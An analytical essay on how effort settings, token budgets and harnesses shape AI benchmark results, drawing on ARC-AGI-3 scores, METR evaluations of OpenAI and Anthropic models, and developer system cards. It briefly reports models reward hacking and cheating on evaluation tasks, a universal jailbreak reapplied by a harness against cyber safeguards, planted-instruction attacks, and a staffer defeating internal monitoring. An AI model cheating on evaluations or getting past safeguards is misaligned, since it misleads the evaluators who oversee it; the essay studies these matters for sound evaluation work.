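A buyer usually cares more about matching cost, which shows what each model achieves for the same money. ARC Prize calculates cost from public retail prices, which include the provider's margin, if any. Prices can also change while the computing stays the same. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI charges 20% less per token for GPT-6.2 Astra than for GPT-6 Astra. If both models used the same number of tokens on a task, the newer one would look 20% cheaper even if OpenAI used the same amount of computing to run it. A cost comparison therefore needs to include the date of the prices.

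The remaining rule is to run each model at its maximum setting, to find the best that each can do. Someone testing for dangerous abilities will often want this. But each developer decides where its scale ends, so one maximum may use far more compute than another, and a developer can take the lead by adding a higher setting to an unchanged model. A model may also score higher at a lower setting than at its maximum.

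Published comparisons do not always follow these rules. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it compared the model at "xhigh" with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI reported that Astra led by 5.5 percentage points at about 5% of Fable's estimated cost per task. If the figures are right, the lower setting label and lower cost make the lead more impressive. However, Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Scoring both models on the same 113 tasks would remove that difference.

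### When the budget decides the ranking

Suppose model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and 45% with 10 million, while model B scores 35% and 55%. If both improve in a straight line against the logarithm of tokens, then with x = log₁₀(tokens / 1 million) their scores in per cent are

A = 40 + 5x

B = 35 + 20x

The lines cross where 5 = 15x, so x = 1/3 and the budget is 10^(1/3) million, or about 2.2 million tokens. A is ahead below that budget and B is ahead above it. Two honest testers, one with a limit of 1 million tokens and the other with 10 million, would publish opposite rankings.

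Now suppose B's tokens cost twice as much as A's. At equal cost, B gets half as many tokens, and the crossing moves to about 5.4 million tokens for A and 2.7 million for B.

| A's tokens | A's score | B's score with the same tokens | B's score at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 41.5% | 41.0% | 35.0% |
| 4 million | 43.0% | 47.0% | 41.0% |
| 6 million | 43.9% | 50.6% | 44.5% |
| 10 million | 45.0% | 55.0% | 49.0% |

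At 4 million tokens, B leads by 4 points if the tester matches tokens and trails by 2 if the tester matches cost. Running each model at its top setting could produce an even wider range of results. If A's top setting used 10 million tokens and B's used 1 million, A would lead by 10 points. If those token counts were swapped, B would lead by 15.

The straight lines are an assumption, because a line can be drawn through any two points. A tester who has measured only the two ends does not know where the curves cross, or whether they cross only once. A third measurement at 2 or 3 million tokens would help. Small benchmarks make the crossing harder to locate. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, which is larger than the gap between these models over much of the range.

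A tester can publish both curves instead of choosing a single winner. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets over a wide range. They point out that both ends of the curve matter for misuse. Low-budget results indicate what people with few resources could do with a model, and high-budget results indicate what a well-funded group could do.

### Matching the setup to the claim

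The right rule for comparing models depends on what the tester wants to establish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three kinds of claim, each with its own setup.

A claim about capability under strong elicitation concerns whether a system can do something when the setup draws out its best credible performance. The tester should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. OpenAI gives the example of its own GPT-5.5, which did better on simulated cyberattacks when the harness used compaction, so a test without compaction would have underestimated its capability. If the tester compares two systems after optimising the setup separately for each, OpenAI recommends labelling the result a system-to-system comparison.

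In a controlled comparison, the tester measures which system does better under shared conditions. The tester keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI, a harness for coding agents, as one possible common harness. Although Codex CLI is open source, OpenAI builds it for OpenAI models, and a competitor's model may work better in another harness.

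To support a claim about safeguard robustness, testers should decide what resources the relevant attacker has and then mount the strongest credible attack those resources allow. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts found a universal jailbreak, an attack pattern that works across many prompts. They used Codex to build a harness that stored the pattern and reapplied it on every turn. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about resistance to simple prompts. OpenAI adds that giving the attacker too large a budget can make a problem look more likely or severe than it is.

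None of these claims justifies matching models by effort label. Strong elicitation comes closest to running each model at its maximum, while a controlled comparison needs equal tokens or equal cost. For safeguards, the budget depends on the attacker's resources. The playbook also calls for evaluators to report the reasoning setting and budget behind a result. It does not settle how outsiders should test for misalignment. In those tests, a harness that lets a model work for longer may also change what the model tries to do.

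OpenAI has an interest in these rules, since strong elicitation tends to raise its models' scores. The distinctions are still useful, and they reveal weaknesses in some popular comparisons of OpenAI's own models.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Two ARC Prize scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden set of games circulated after the model's release in September 2026. It scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's context management (retained reasoning and compaction).

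The two runs also differ in effort, with the lower score coming from "max" and the higher one from "high". ARC Prize published every combination, so a reader can separate the effects.

| Effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Difference (points) | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
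| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

At max effort, changing the harness adds 35.9 points. Going from max to high effort within the adapter adds the other 1.3 points of the headline gap. ARC Prize's testing policy is to run each configuration only once, so the 1.3 points can't be distinguished from chance and aren't evidence that "high" is the better setting.

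The effect of the harness depends on the setting. It is 35.9 points at the max setting and 80.5 points at the low setting, so a statement such as "the adapter adds 37 points" is true only for one pair of settings.

Matching cost does not close the gap either. The cheapest run in the Standard harness cost more than the most expensive run with the adapter and scored 34 points lower. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, probably because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning does not have to work out the game again after each move, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

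The scoring rule may widen the gap further. At the benchmark's launch in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* described how each level's score depends on the number of actions taken:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², with a maximum of 1

A model that finishes a level with twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for that level. The percentages therefore measure efficiency as well as success, and a model that doesn't retain what it has learned and explores again loses points quickly.

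The two harnesses measure different things, so comparing scores across them was an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, a still very large improvement of about 55 points instead of 92.

Later results show that the harness can also change the order of models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2%, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 49.8%. With the adapter, Astra reaches 100% and Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably also with an adapter, which would put it behind Astra. The Standard order deserves more weight because the adapter scores are within 3 points of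 each other and close to the ceiling. The gain from the adapter also varies by model, from roughly 17 points for Fable to 48 for Argon, so an auditor cannot convert one kind of score into the other by adding a constant.

### How evaluators choose and publish settings

ARC Prize publishes more about its settings than most evaluators. For each new model, it writes a configuration with the model's name, reasoning levels and token limits, and it keeps its testing code public. It often tests several reasoning levels and promises to explain why it left any out, for example because requests kept timing out. Tools are off unless otherwise noted in the configuration file. Readers can also watch replays of the ARC-AGI-3 runs.

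ARC Prize does not fully follow its own policy, however. The policy caps each run at $10,000, but all twelve of Astra's runs in the table cost more. ARC Prize's *Results* also puts scores from both harnesses in one column, including 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6. Reading that column as a ranking repeats the mistake that TNW described.

METR follows a set procedure to adapt its setup to each model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try a new model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold (METR's word for a harness) and fix faults that cause spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, up to a token and time limit. Afterwards they check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens.

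That last check affects how to read METR's chart of rising time horizons. METR tries to give each model enough tokens that the token limit does not limit its performance, so the chart does not compare models at equal budgets. Part of the rise may come from newer models making use of more compute. UK AISI avoids this problem in its cyber horizons by using a fixed token cap, but the cap leads it to underestimate the newest models.

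METR's page does not give the effort level or token limit for each point on the chart, so readers cannot tell from the chart alone whether a newer model also had a higher limit or a different effort setting. METR has published some limits elsewhere, including the 32 million tokens it allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it releases its raw data and analysis code. It is more explicit about other changes. When METR enlarged the task suite and moved to UK AISI's Inspect software for version 1.1 of the series, it announced the change and retested models, as OpenAI notes with approval. The page also records a March 2026 correction to a statistical error that had affected the measurements.

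Scoring decisions can matter as much as settings. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, according to OpenAI's playbook. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or its scoring. Anyone comparing that figure with another model's needs to know whether METR treated reward hacking the same way for both.

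Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, republishes METR's figures instead of measuring time horizons itself. Epoch's *METR Time Horizons* describes a model's result as the longest task it can complete, but METR's headline figure is the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. An auditor who finds a time horizon on Epoch's site should consult METR for the definition and the settings.

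Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, includes the setting in the name of an entry, as in "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". Other leaderboards could adopt this simple practice. The label shows that the result belongs to one configuration, and "fallback" indicates that a second model may have handled some requests. The label does not give the number of tokens used.

### One protocol or a setup for each model

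The main argument for a single protocol is that it makes score differences easier to interpret. If the tasks, harness and budget stay the same, the tester cannot favour one model by spending more time on its setup. ARC Prize introduced its verified scores partly because developers and outside testers used different prompts and task selections, so their results could not be compared.

A fixed harness also stops people from building the answer into the software. The Decoder reported tests with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score mostly reflected what the harness's builders knew about that game.

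But equal treatment can still disadvantage one model. For example, the official ARC-AGI-3 harness discarded reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If it did, the shared protocol treated the two models less equally than it appeared to.

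Tuning the setup to each model avoids such accidents and gives a better picture of what customers or attackers can achieve. But it also makes scores depend on the skill and time spent on tuning. A developer that sends engineers and detailed advice may get a higher score than one that leaves the evaluator to work alone. An old model may look worse than a new one partly because nobody has tuned its setup since its release.

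François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize, has proposed a workable boundary between acceptable and unacceptable test setups. He rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, and accepts general-purpose settings that the provider offers to all API users. He concedes that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", but accepts this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

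Tuning should take priority in a safety decision about one model, because an unnecessarily weak setup could hide a dangerous ability. A fixed protocol is more useful for a ranking or a trend over time, provided that the evaluator retests older models whenever the protocol changes. Running both is better if the budget allows, since a large gap between the two scores indicates that they depend heavily on the harness. An evaluator who can run only one could standardise the tuning itself, giving every model the same development tasks, choice of harnesses and number of staff hours. METR's procedure already has some of these features, though its page does not include the staff time spent on each model.

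## What developers tell evaluators in private

An evaluator can adapt its tests only to settings it knows about. For an unreleased model, it has to learn them from the developer, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 is unusually well documented because METR published the dates, a summary of OpenAI's answers and the main terms of the arrangement.

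### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

On 4 November, OpenAI gave METR access to an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. A day later it added an interface that showed the model's raw reasoning. This interface came without zero data retention, a promise not to store what users send, so OpenAI could have kept copies of METR's test material. Evaluators also need to keep some material secret, because a hidden task loses much of its value once a developer can train on it.

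Also on 5 November, METR sent OpenAI its Developer Assurances checklist, a series of questions about the model and the company. OpenAI answered the most critical parts on 10 November. It also supplied its scores on other benchmarks and confidential information about how long it might have used similarly capable models internally before release.

METR received a second checkpoint on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat it as final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected results from that checkpoint and said METR should ideally repeat its tests. All results in METR's report date from after this warning, except those labelled as coming from the early checkpoint. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version on 14 November and published the report on 19 November. The report does not describe the bug, which METR learned about only because OpenAI disclosed it.

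The budget of 32 million tokens per attempt was METR's largest up to then, partly because OpenAI's API had no parameter for requesting several responses in one call. The report gives this budget but not the reasoning effort setting, so readers can't tell how much reasoning METR asked the model to do.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post before publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR could freely publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public. That would presumably include a test at an effort level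 that customers can select, but not a test at a setting that only OpenAI's staff can use.

### What the elicitation assurance covers

METR summarises OpenAI's answers as developer assurances, which are statements an evaluator relies on without checking them. Some concern training, such as OpenAI's statement that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. The assurance closest to inference settings is that OpenAI had shared any "elicitation techniques or internal tools known to drastically improve performance". METR assumed this was true without verifying it.

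It made sense for METR to ask about drastic improvements because it wanted to know whether further development could become dangerous within six months. In a pessimistic projection, OpenAI's models reached a 50% time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR set its upper bound at 20 hours, which it still considered too short for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. If better settings lengthened every horizon by the same proportion, the increase would have to be about half (20 / 13.4 = 1.49) to take the projection past that bound. An undisclosed tripling would have undermined METR's argument, but a 10% gain would hardly have mattered.

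The assurance is much less useful to an auditor who needs an accurate score. OpenAI gave no threshold for "drastically", and several smaller gains can combine into a large one. Suppose OpenAI knew of three independent improvements that each lengthened the horizon by 30%, and considered none of them drastic. Its statement would still be true, but together the improvements would multiply the horizon by 1.3³, or about 2.2. That would raise METR's estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 5 hours 56 minutes, just above the top of its 95% confidence interval.

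The word "known" limits the assurance to what OpenAI had learned. If its staff had never run the model with 100 million tokens per attempt, they had nothing to disclose about that budget. METR's summary also omits the highest compute OpenAI had tried and the resulting score. METR found that the model gained little beyond 5 million tokens, which reduces this worry, but only for METR's harness.

Internal-only settings are harder to classify. OpenAI could regard a higher effort level reserved for its staff as a technique, or as an ordinary setting that uses more compute. "Shared" is also ambiguous, since a company can describe a tool without providing a working version. METR estimated a time horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness. METR suspects that Codex suits different kinds of work, but the result could also mean that METR's staff lacked some practical knowledge about using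 Codex well.

OpenAI gave a related assurance that it knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results. A score far above the trend would have contradicted METR's conclusion that the model was an on-trend improvement, so the assurance implies that OpenAI knew of no such score. The assurance would still hold if OpenAI knew of a moderately higher score at ten times the compute, because that score and METR's could both be correct for their own settings.

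An evaluator could get more informative answers by asking:

- At what highest effort level and largest token budget have the company's staff run this model on comparable tasks, and what did it score?
- Which settings or modes can staff use that the evaluator cannot?
- Which changes to settings or harness improved results by more than 10%?

A developer could answer all of these without explaining how any setting works.

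### From a checklist to a questionnaire

These exchanges have quickly become more systematic. In a 2024 statement quoted in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its work with companies as informal pilots without formal access commitments. The checklist first appeared in the evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading.

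Outsiders could not judge those answers. Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online discussion that METR had redacted the checklist's specific wording, but said the redactions did not affect its conclusions. He also agreed that METR should have specified that it tested gpt-5-thinking, since "GPT-5" covered several models. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report was more open because it at least summarised each assurance.

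OpenAI provided more for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR reported on in June 2026. It gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without some safeguards), access to raw reasoning, and a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. It also updated its answers to the key claims in a questionnaire from an earlier METR project. The non-disclosure agreement and the approval requirement remained.

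The setup guide addresses a real problem, because Codex had performed badly in METR's earlier tests. It also fits OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations, published four weeks before METR's report. In the playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to run its models through Codex at least as a baseline, and promises specific advice on getting the strongest performance. That advice could well include effort levels and token budgets, but METR does not describe the guide's contents.

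METR's account of the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation gives neither the effort level nor the token budget. The playbook asks evaluators to report both, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". METR's main finding was that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, by exploiting flaws in tasks or breaking their rules, more often than any public model it had tested in the same type of harness. The estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR considers neither figure robust. Sun and colleagues found that the same model searched for answers online far more often at "xhigh" effort than at "low". Without the effort level, readers cannot tell whether METR's cheating rate applies to the settings most customers use.

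The questionnaire came from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with information about the models' capabilities, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR's summary does not mention inference settings or reproduce the questions, so an auditor cannot assume that OpenAI's updated answers for GPT-5.6 Sol cover those settings.

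The pilot gave METR more editorial independence than the earlier evaluations. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR sent them a draft a week ahead only as a courtesy. But they could redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could therefore redact an effort level or compute figure without readers knowing.

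Any company could also withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information. METR names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether another company began and then left. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including which redactions it contested. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

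### Where settings belong on a scale of access

Evaluators and developers could avoid some of these gaps by agreeing in advance on what evaluators should receive. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this. It separates access to the model, information about it and time for testing, and combines them into three levels.

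| Level | Access to the model | Information about how it runs | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, raw reasoning, and versions with fewer safeguards | System prompt, tools and permissions | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also custom training, control over how the model picks tokens, and token probabilities | Also inference-time settings and non-public tool configurations | Large jumps in capability |
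| AL3 | Also the model's internal workings | Also the design of the agent's harness | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

The levels are cumulative. AL1 and AL2 include at least 20 business days for testing, which the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would not have met even the AL1 minimum.

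Charnock and colleagues put inference-time settings in AL2 because leaks of sensitive configurations could expose a company's intellectual property or weaken its security. Their only example is sampling parameters, which control how a model picks each token, and they do not discuss effort levels or token budgets separately. They also note that evaluators with little time may not be able to use additional information.

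Effort levels and budgets should be in AL1. An evaluator who can only send queries still has to choose an effort level or accept a default. Most of this information is low-risk to disclose, since developers already publish the effort levels that customers can select. AL1 also includes the developer's assertions about its elicitation techniques, which are hard for an evaluator to interpret without knowing the settings used.

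Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, but a minor update can change the reasoning settings. An evaluator who didn't notice the lower default effort on Claude Opus 5.5 could have mistaken its effect for a loss of ability.

The case for AL2 is stronger for the mechanisms behind the settings, because knowing how a pro mode chooses between parallel attempts, or how a server assigns compute, could help a competitor. The category could be divided so that a developer lists every setting at AL1, including those available only to its staff, with its limits and default, and explains at AL2 how the settings work. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 within companies' reach today, so this division would matter most for evaluations that stop at AL1.

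### What other developers provide

Public information about these arrangements is uneven. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the only model evaluations METR lists as partnerships are of OpenAI and Anthropic models, most recently Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Google and Meta shared internal models and information for the pilot. xAI has given METR access and tokens, but METR does not say which models or settings this covered.

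Anthropic has given METR unusually extensive material. For a review of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR nevertheless concluded in its original *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

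From mid-August to late October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, which METR knew only by substitute codenames. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR estimated Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. To check this estimate, an auditor would need to know whether Anthropic tested older and newer models with comparable inference compute.

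Anthropic also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company, in September 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish describes METR's 11-week investigation as separate from Anthropic's commitment. Auditors therefore cannot assume that embedded evaluators will get the same access METR had.

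Neither pledge, as reported, specifies whether embedded evaluators may see the settings and token logs of internal runs, or whether they may publish what they find. Those two permissions would determine how much the evaluators could contribute on inference compute. An earlier exercise suggests that evaluators can work productively inside a company. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.

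### Why developers withhold information

McCandlish gives two reasons for Anthropic's extensive redactions to METR's November 2026 report. Details of what was speeding up Anthropic's research were commercially sensitive, and publishing them could show competitors how to move faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions were missing.

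The roadmap argument is reasonable for research methods. It is much weaker for the effort level and token cap used in a particular test, because a competitor could learn little from them about how to build a better model. The compute behind a company's best internal result is one borderline case, since rivals could learn from it what is achievable and at what price. The company could give the exact figure to the evaluator and let the evaluator publish a range. McCandlish's argument also concerns publication, and Anthropic had already shown METR the underlying data.

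Another worry is that outsiders could copy the model. Charnock and colleagues note that someone who can see token probabilities may be able to infer parts of a model's architecture. A competitor could also train its own model to imitate raw reasoning. An effort label or token count reveals neither the architecture nor the reasoning. OpenAI has shared raw reasoning with METR, so it would struggle to argue that a token budget is too sensitive to share with METR.

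Evaluators also work with competing companies and could carry knowledge from one to another, even by accident. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how it tries to prevent this. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, and only researchers evaluating that model can see its output. For each evaluation, METR makes a private copy of its agent and analysis code. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips and near-misses. These measures contributed to a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of security controls at one point in time, not how well they work over a longer period.

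Such rules protect developers, but they also restrict what evaluators can tell the public. METR's policy forbids staff from using non-public information to comment on AI companies. If a company advertised a score without mentioning that it came from an unusually expensive setting, METR might know this but be unable to say so, and its silence would not be evidence that the claim was fair.

Staff time is the most practical objection. Anthropic once said that working with METR had required significant science and engineering support. A commenter on the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who appeared to have first-hand knowledge, said that Anthropic had to keep a model running for METR while rebuilding its own systems, and that the contacts on both sides kept changing. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting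 common standards to reduce time spent negotiating. Keeping an unreleased model available to outsiders may still take considerable work, but listing its settings should take very little, because the developer's own testers need that list too.

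## What developers publish and what they leave out

Developers publish some of the settings behind their test results, but usually too few for an outsider to repeat a test. The more open companies usually give the number of attempts in a cybersecurity test. They report effort levels less consistently, and they rarely give the total number of tokens a model could use.

A report can mislead readers without being dishonest, for example if the developer omits a setting or labels it so loosely that readers understand it in different ways. To call the report deceptive, an outsider would also need evidence that the developer knew readers would reach a false conclusion and wanted them to. No such evidence is public for any of the cases below.

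### Three reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a standard they had helped write for reporting chemical and biological tests. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

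STREAM has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so no more than 23 apply to any one test. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all, and then all three settled the disagreements. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The researchers also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

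Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. No report met the other seven, which include a sufficiently detailed description of elicitation. The reports often gave basic information about elicitation, but not enough for readers to tell whether a better prompt, a different harness or more inference compute would have raised the score. Coverage also varied between tests in the same report. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

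These counts are limited evidence about inference compute. STREAM treats elicitation as one criterion, so a failing score does not show whether the developer left out the effort level, the prompt or something else. The study covered only one area of risk, and Reed and colleagues accept that other reviewers could reasonably score some items differently.

One example shows how test conditions can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. A reader without specialist knowledge would have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had named the easier format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's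 report, so this was not concealment.

Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold elicitation details because the details could help attackers or have commercial value. They propose that a developer publish what it can and show the rest to an independent body, which would publicly confirm that the elicitation followed good practice. The security argument is weak for publicly available effort levels, since an attacker can try them all.

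### A wider comparison

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared eight developers, looking for the elicitation methods that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives as examples. One of these is adapting the compute used during a test. In an earlier edition covering seven developers, it asked a narrower question about parallel compute and tools.

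| Developer | Earlier edition | Later edition | Model in the later edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 attempts at hacking challenges, 5 at a virology test | Flexible token limits in cyber tests, 5 attempts in virology, extended thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | 12 attempts at hacking challenges, often 1 in self-improvement tests, most common of 32 answers in some biology tests | 12 attempts in cyber tests, several in self-improvement tests | GPT-5 |
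| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | 10–50 attempts in cyber tests, 50 retries in tests for deceptive behaviour, time limits in research tests | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Meta | None mentioned | Not mentioned | Llama 4 |
| xAI | No tests reported | Not mentioned | Grok 4 |
| DeepSeek | No tests reported | Not mentioned | R1 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | No tests reported | Not mentioned | GLM-4.6 |
| Alibaba | Not covered | Not mentioned | Qwen3-Max |

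The attempt counts matter because Anthropic and OpenAI both counted a hacking challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. At a 5% chance per attempt, 30 independent attempts would solve a challenge 79% of the time, compared with the 46% calculated earlier for 12 attempts. The companies' solve rates are therefore not comparable, and readers know this only because both companies published their attempt counts.

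Google's figures for machine-learning research also let readers compare total running time. Google gave its model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, which is about 32 hours either way.

The later edition is less precise about the other five companies. "Not mentioned" could mean that a developer ran tests without describing the elicitation or that it published no tests at all, a distinction the earlier edition made. The institute also gives credit for any mention of a method, so Anthropic's "flexible token constraints" count even though the comparison gives no number of tokens. Neither edition records effort levels. Most of the models have since been replaced, so these entries are a poor guide to what xAI or Google publishes now.

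### Two reports from 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) show how much a recent report can include. Meta's report covers a fairly small coding model whose weights anyone can download. It shows what Meta can document, but may not reflect its practice for its most capable models.

The table below covers the text and tables of the two reports, but not their charts. The first five rows are about what models can do, and the last three are about how they behave.

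| Tests | Effort | Budget | Attempts | How attempts become a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: cyber benchmarks | Given for some results | Several scores reported against output tokens | 4 or 5 on two benchmarks | Best of four, or credit pooled over five |
| OpenAI: expert-supervised hacking | "Ultra" | Hours, and up to 64 subagents | Not given | Working exploit |
| OpenAI: biology (GPT-6 Sol and Luna) | Not given | Not given | 1 on three tests, 32 on another | Single answer, or most common answer |
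| Meta: hacking challenges | "High" for gpt-oss, no levels for the others | 65,536 output tokens and 15 minutes | 10 | Solved if any attempt succeeds |
| Meta: chemistry and biology | As above | 65,536 output tokens | Repeated | Average |
| OpenAI: alignment | Mostly maximum | Not given | Repeated | Share of runs with the behaviour |
| OpenAI: planted instructions (run by Gray Swan) | Not given | Not given | Up to 15 | Attack succeeds if any attempt works |
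| Meta: undesirable behaviour | As above | 65,536 output tokens | Repeated | Average |

OpenAI explains its scoring of cyber benchmarks well. ExploitBench has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for up to 16 steps towards a working attack. OpenAI gives the model five attempts and counts every step it reaches in any of them, so a model can earn credit for a combination of steps it never achieved in a single attempt. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort tested. OpenAI warns that the model may have seen some of these vulnerabilities in training, and it built a second version from newer ones, on which Astra's success rate was 31.5%.

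On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, OpenAI reports results for one attempt and for four. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. The token counts OpenAI reports for the four-attempt scores include all four attempts. Other developers could easily copy this practice.

Irregular's results, included in the same card, show how much the rule for combining attempts can matter. Astra solved nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once, but its average success rate over the same runs was 59%.

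The expert-supervised tests are harder to interpret. OpenAI ran Astra at "Ultra" effort in its Codex harness, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model that take on parts of the work). Astra broke into a browser build after 29 hours and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI does not define "Ultra" or give the total number of tokens in its account of the test. An outsider therefore could not estimate how much compute the attack used, because 64 subagents could use far more in 29 hours than one.

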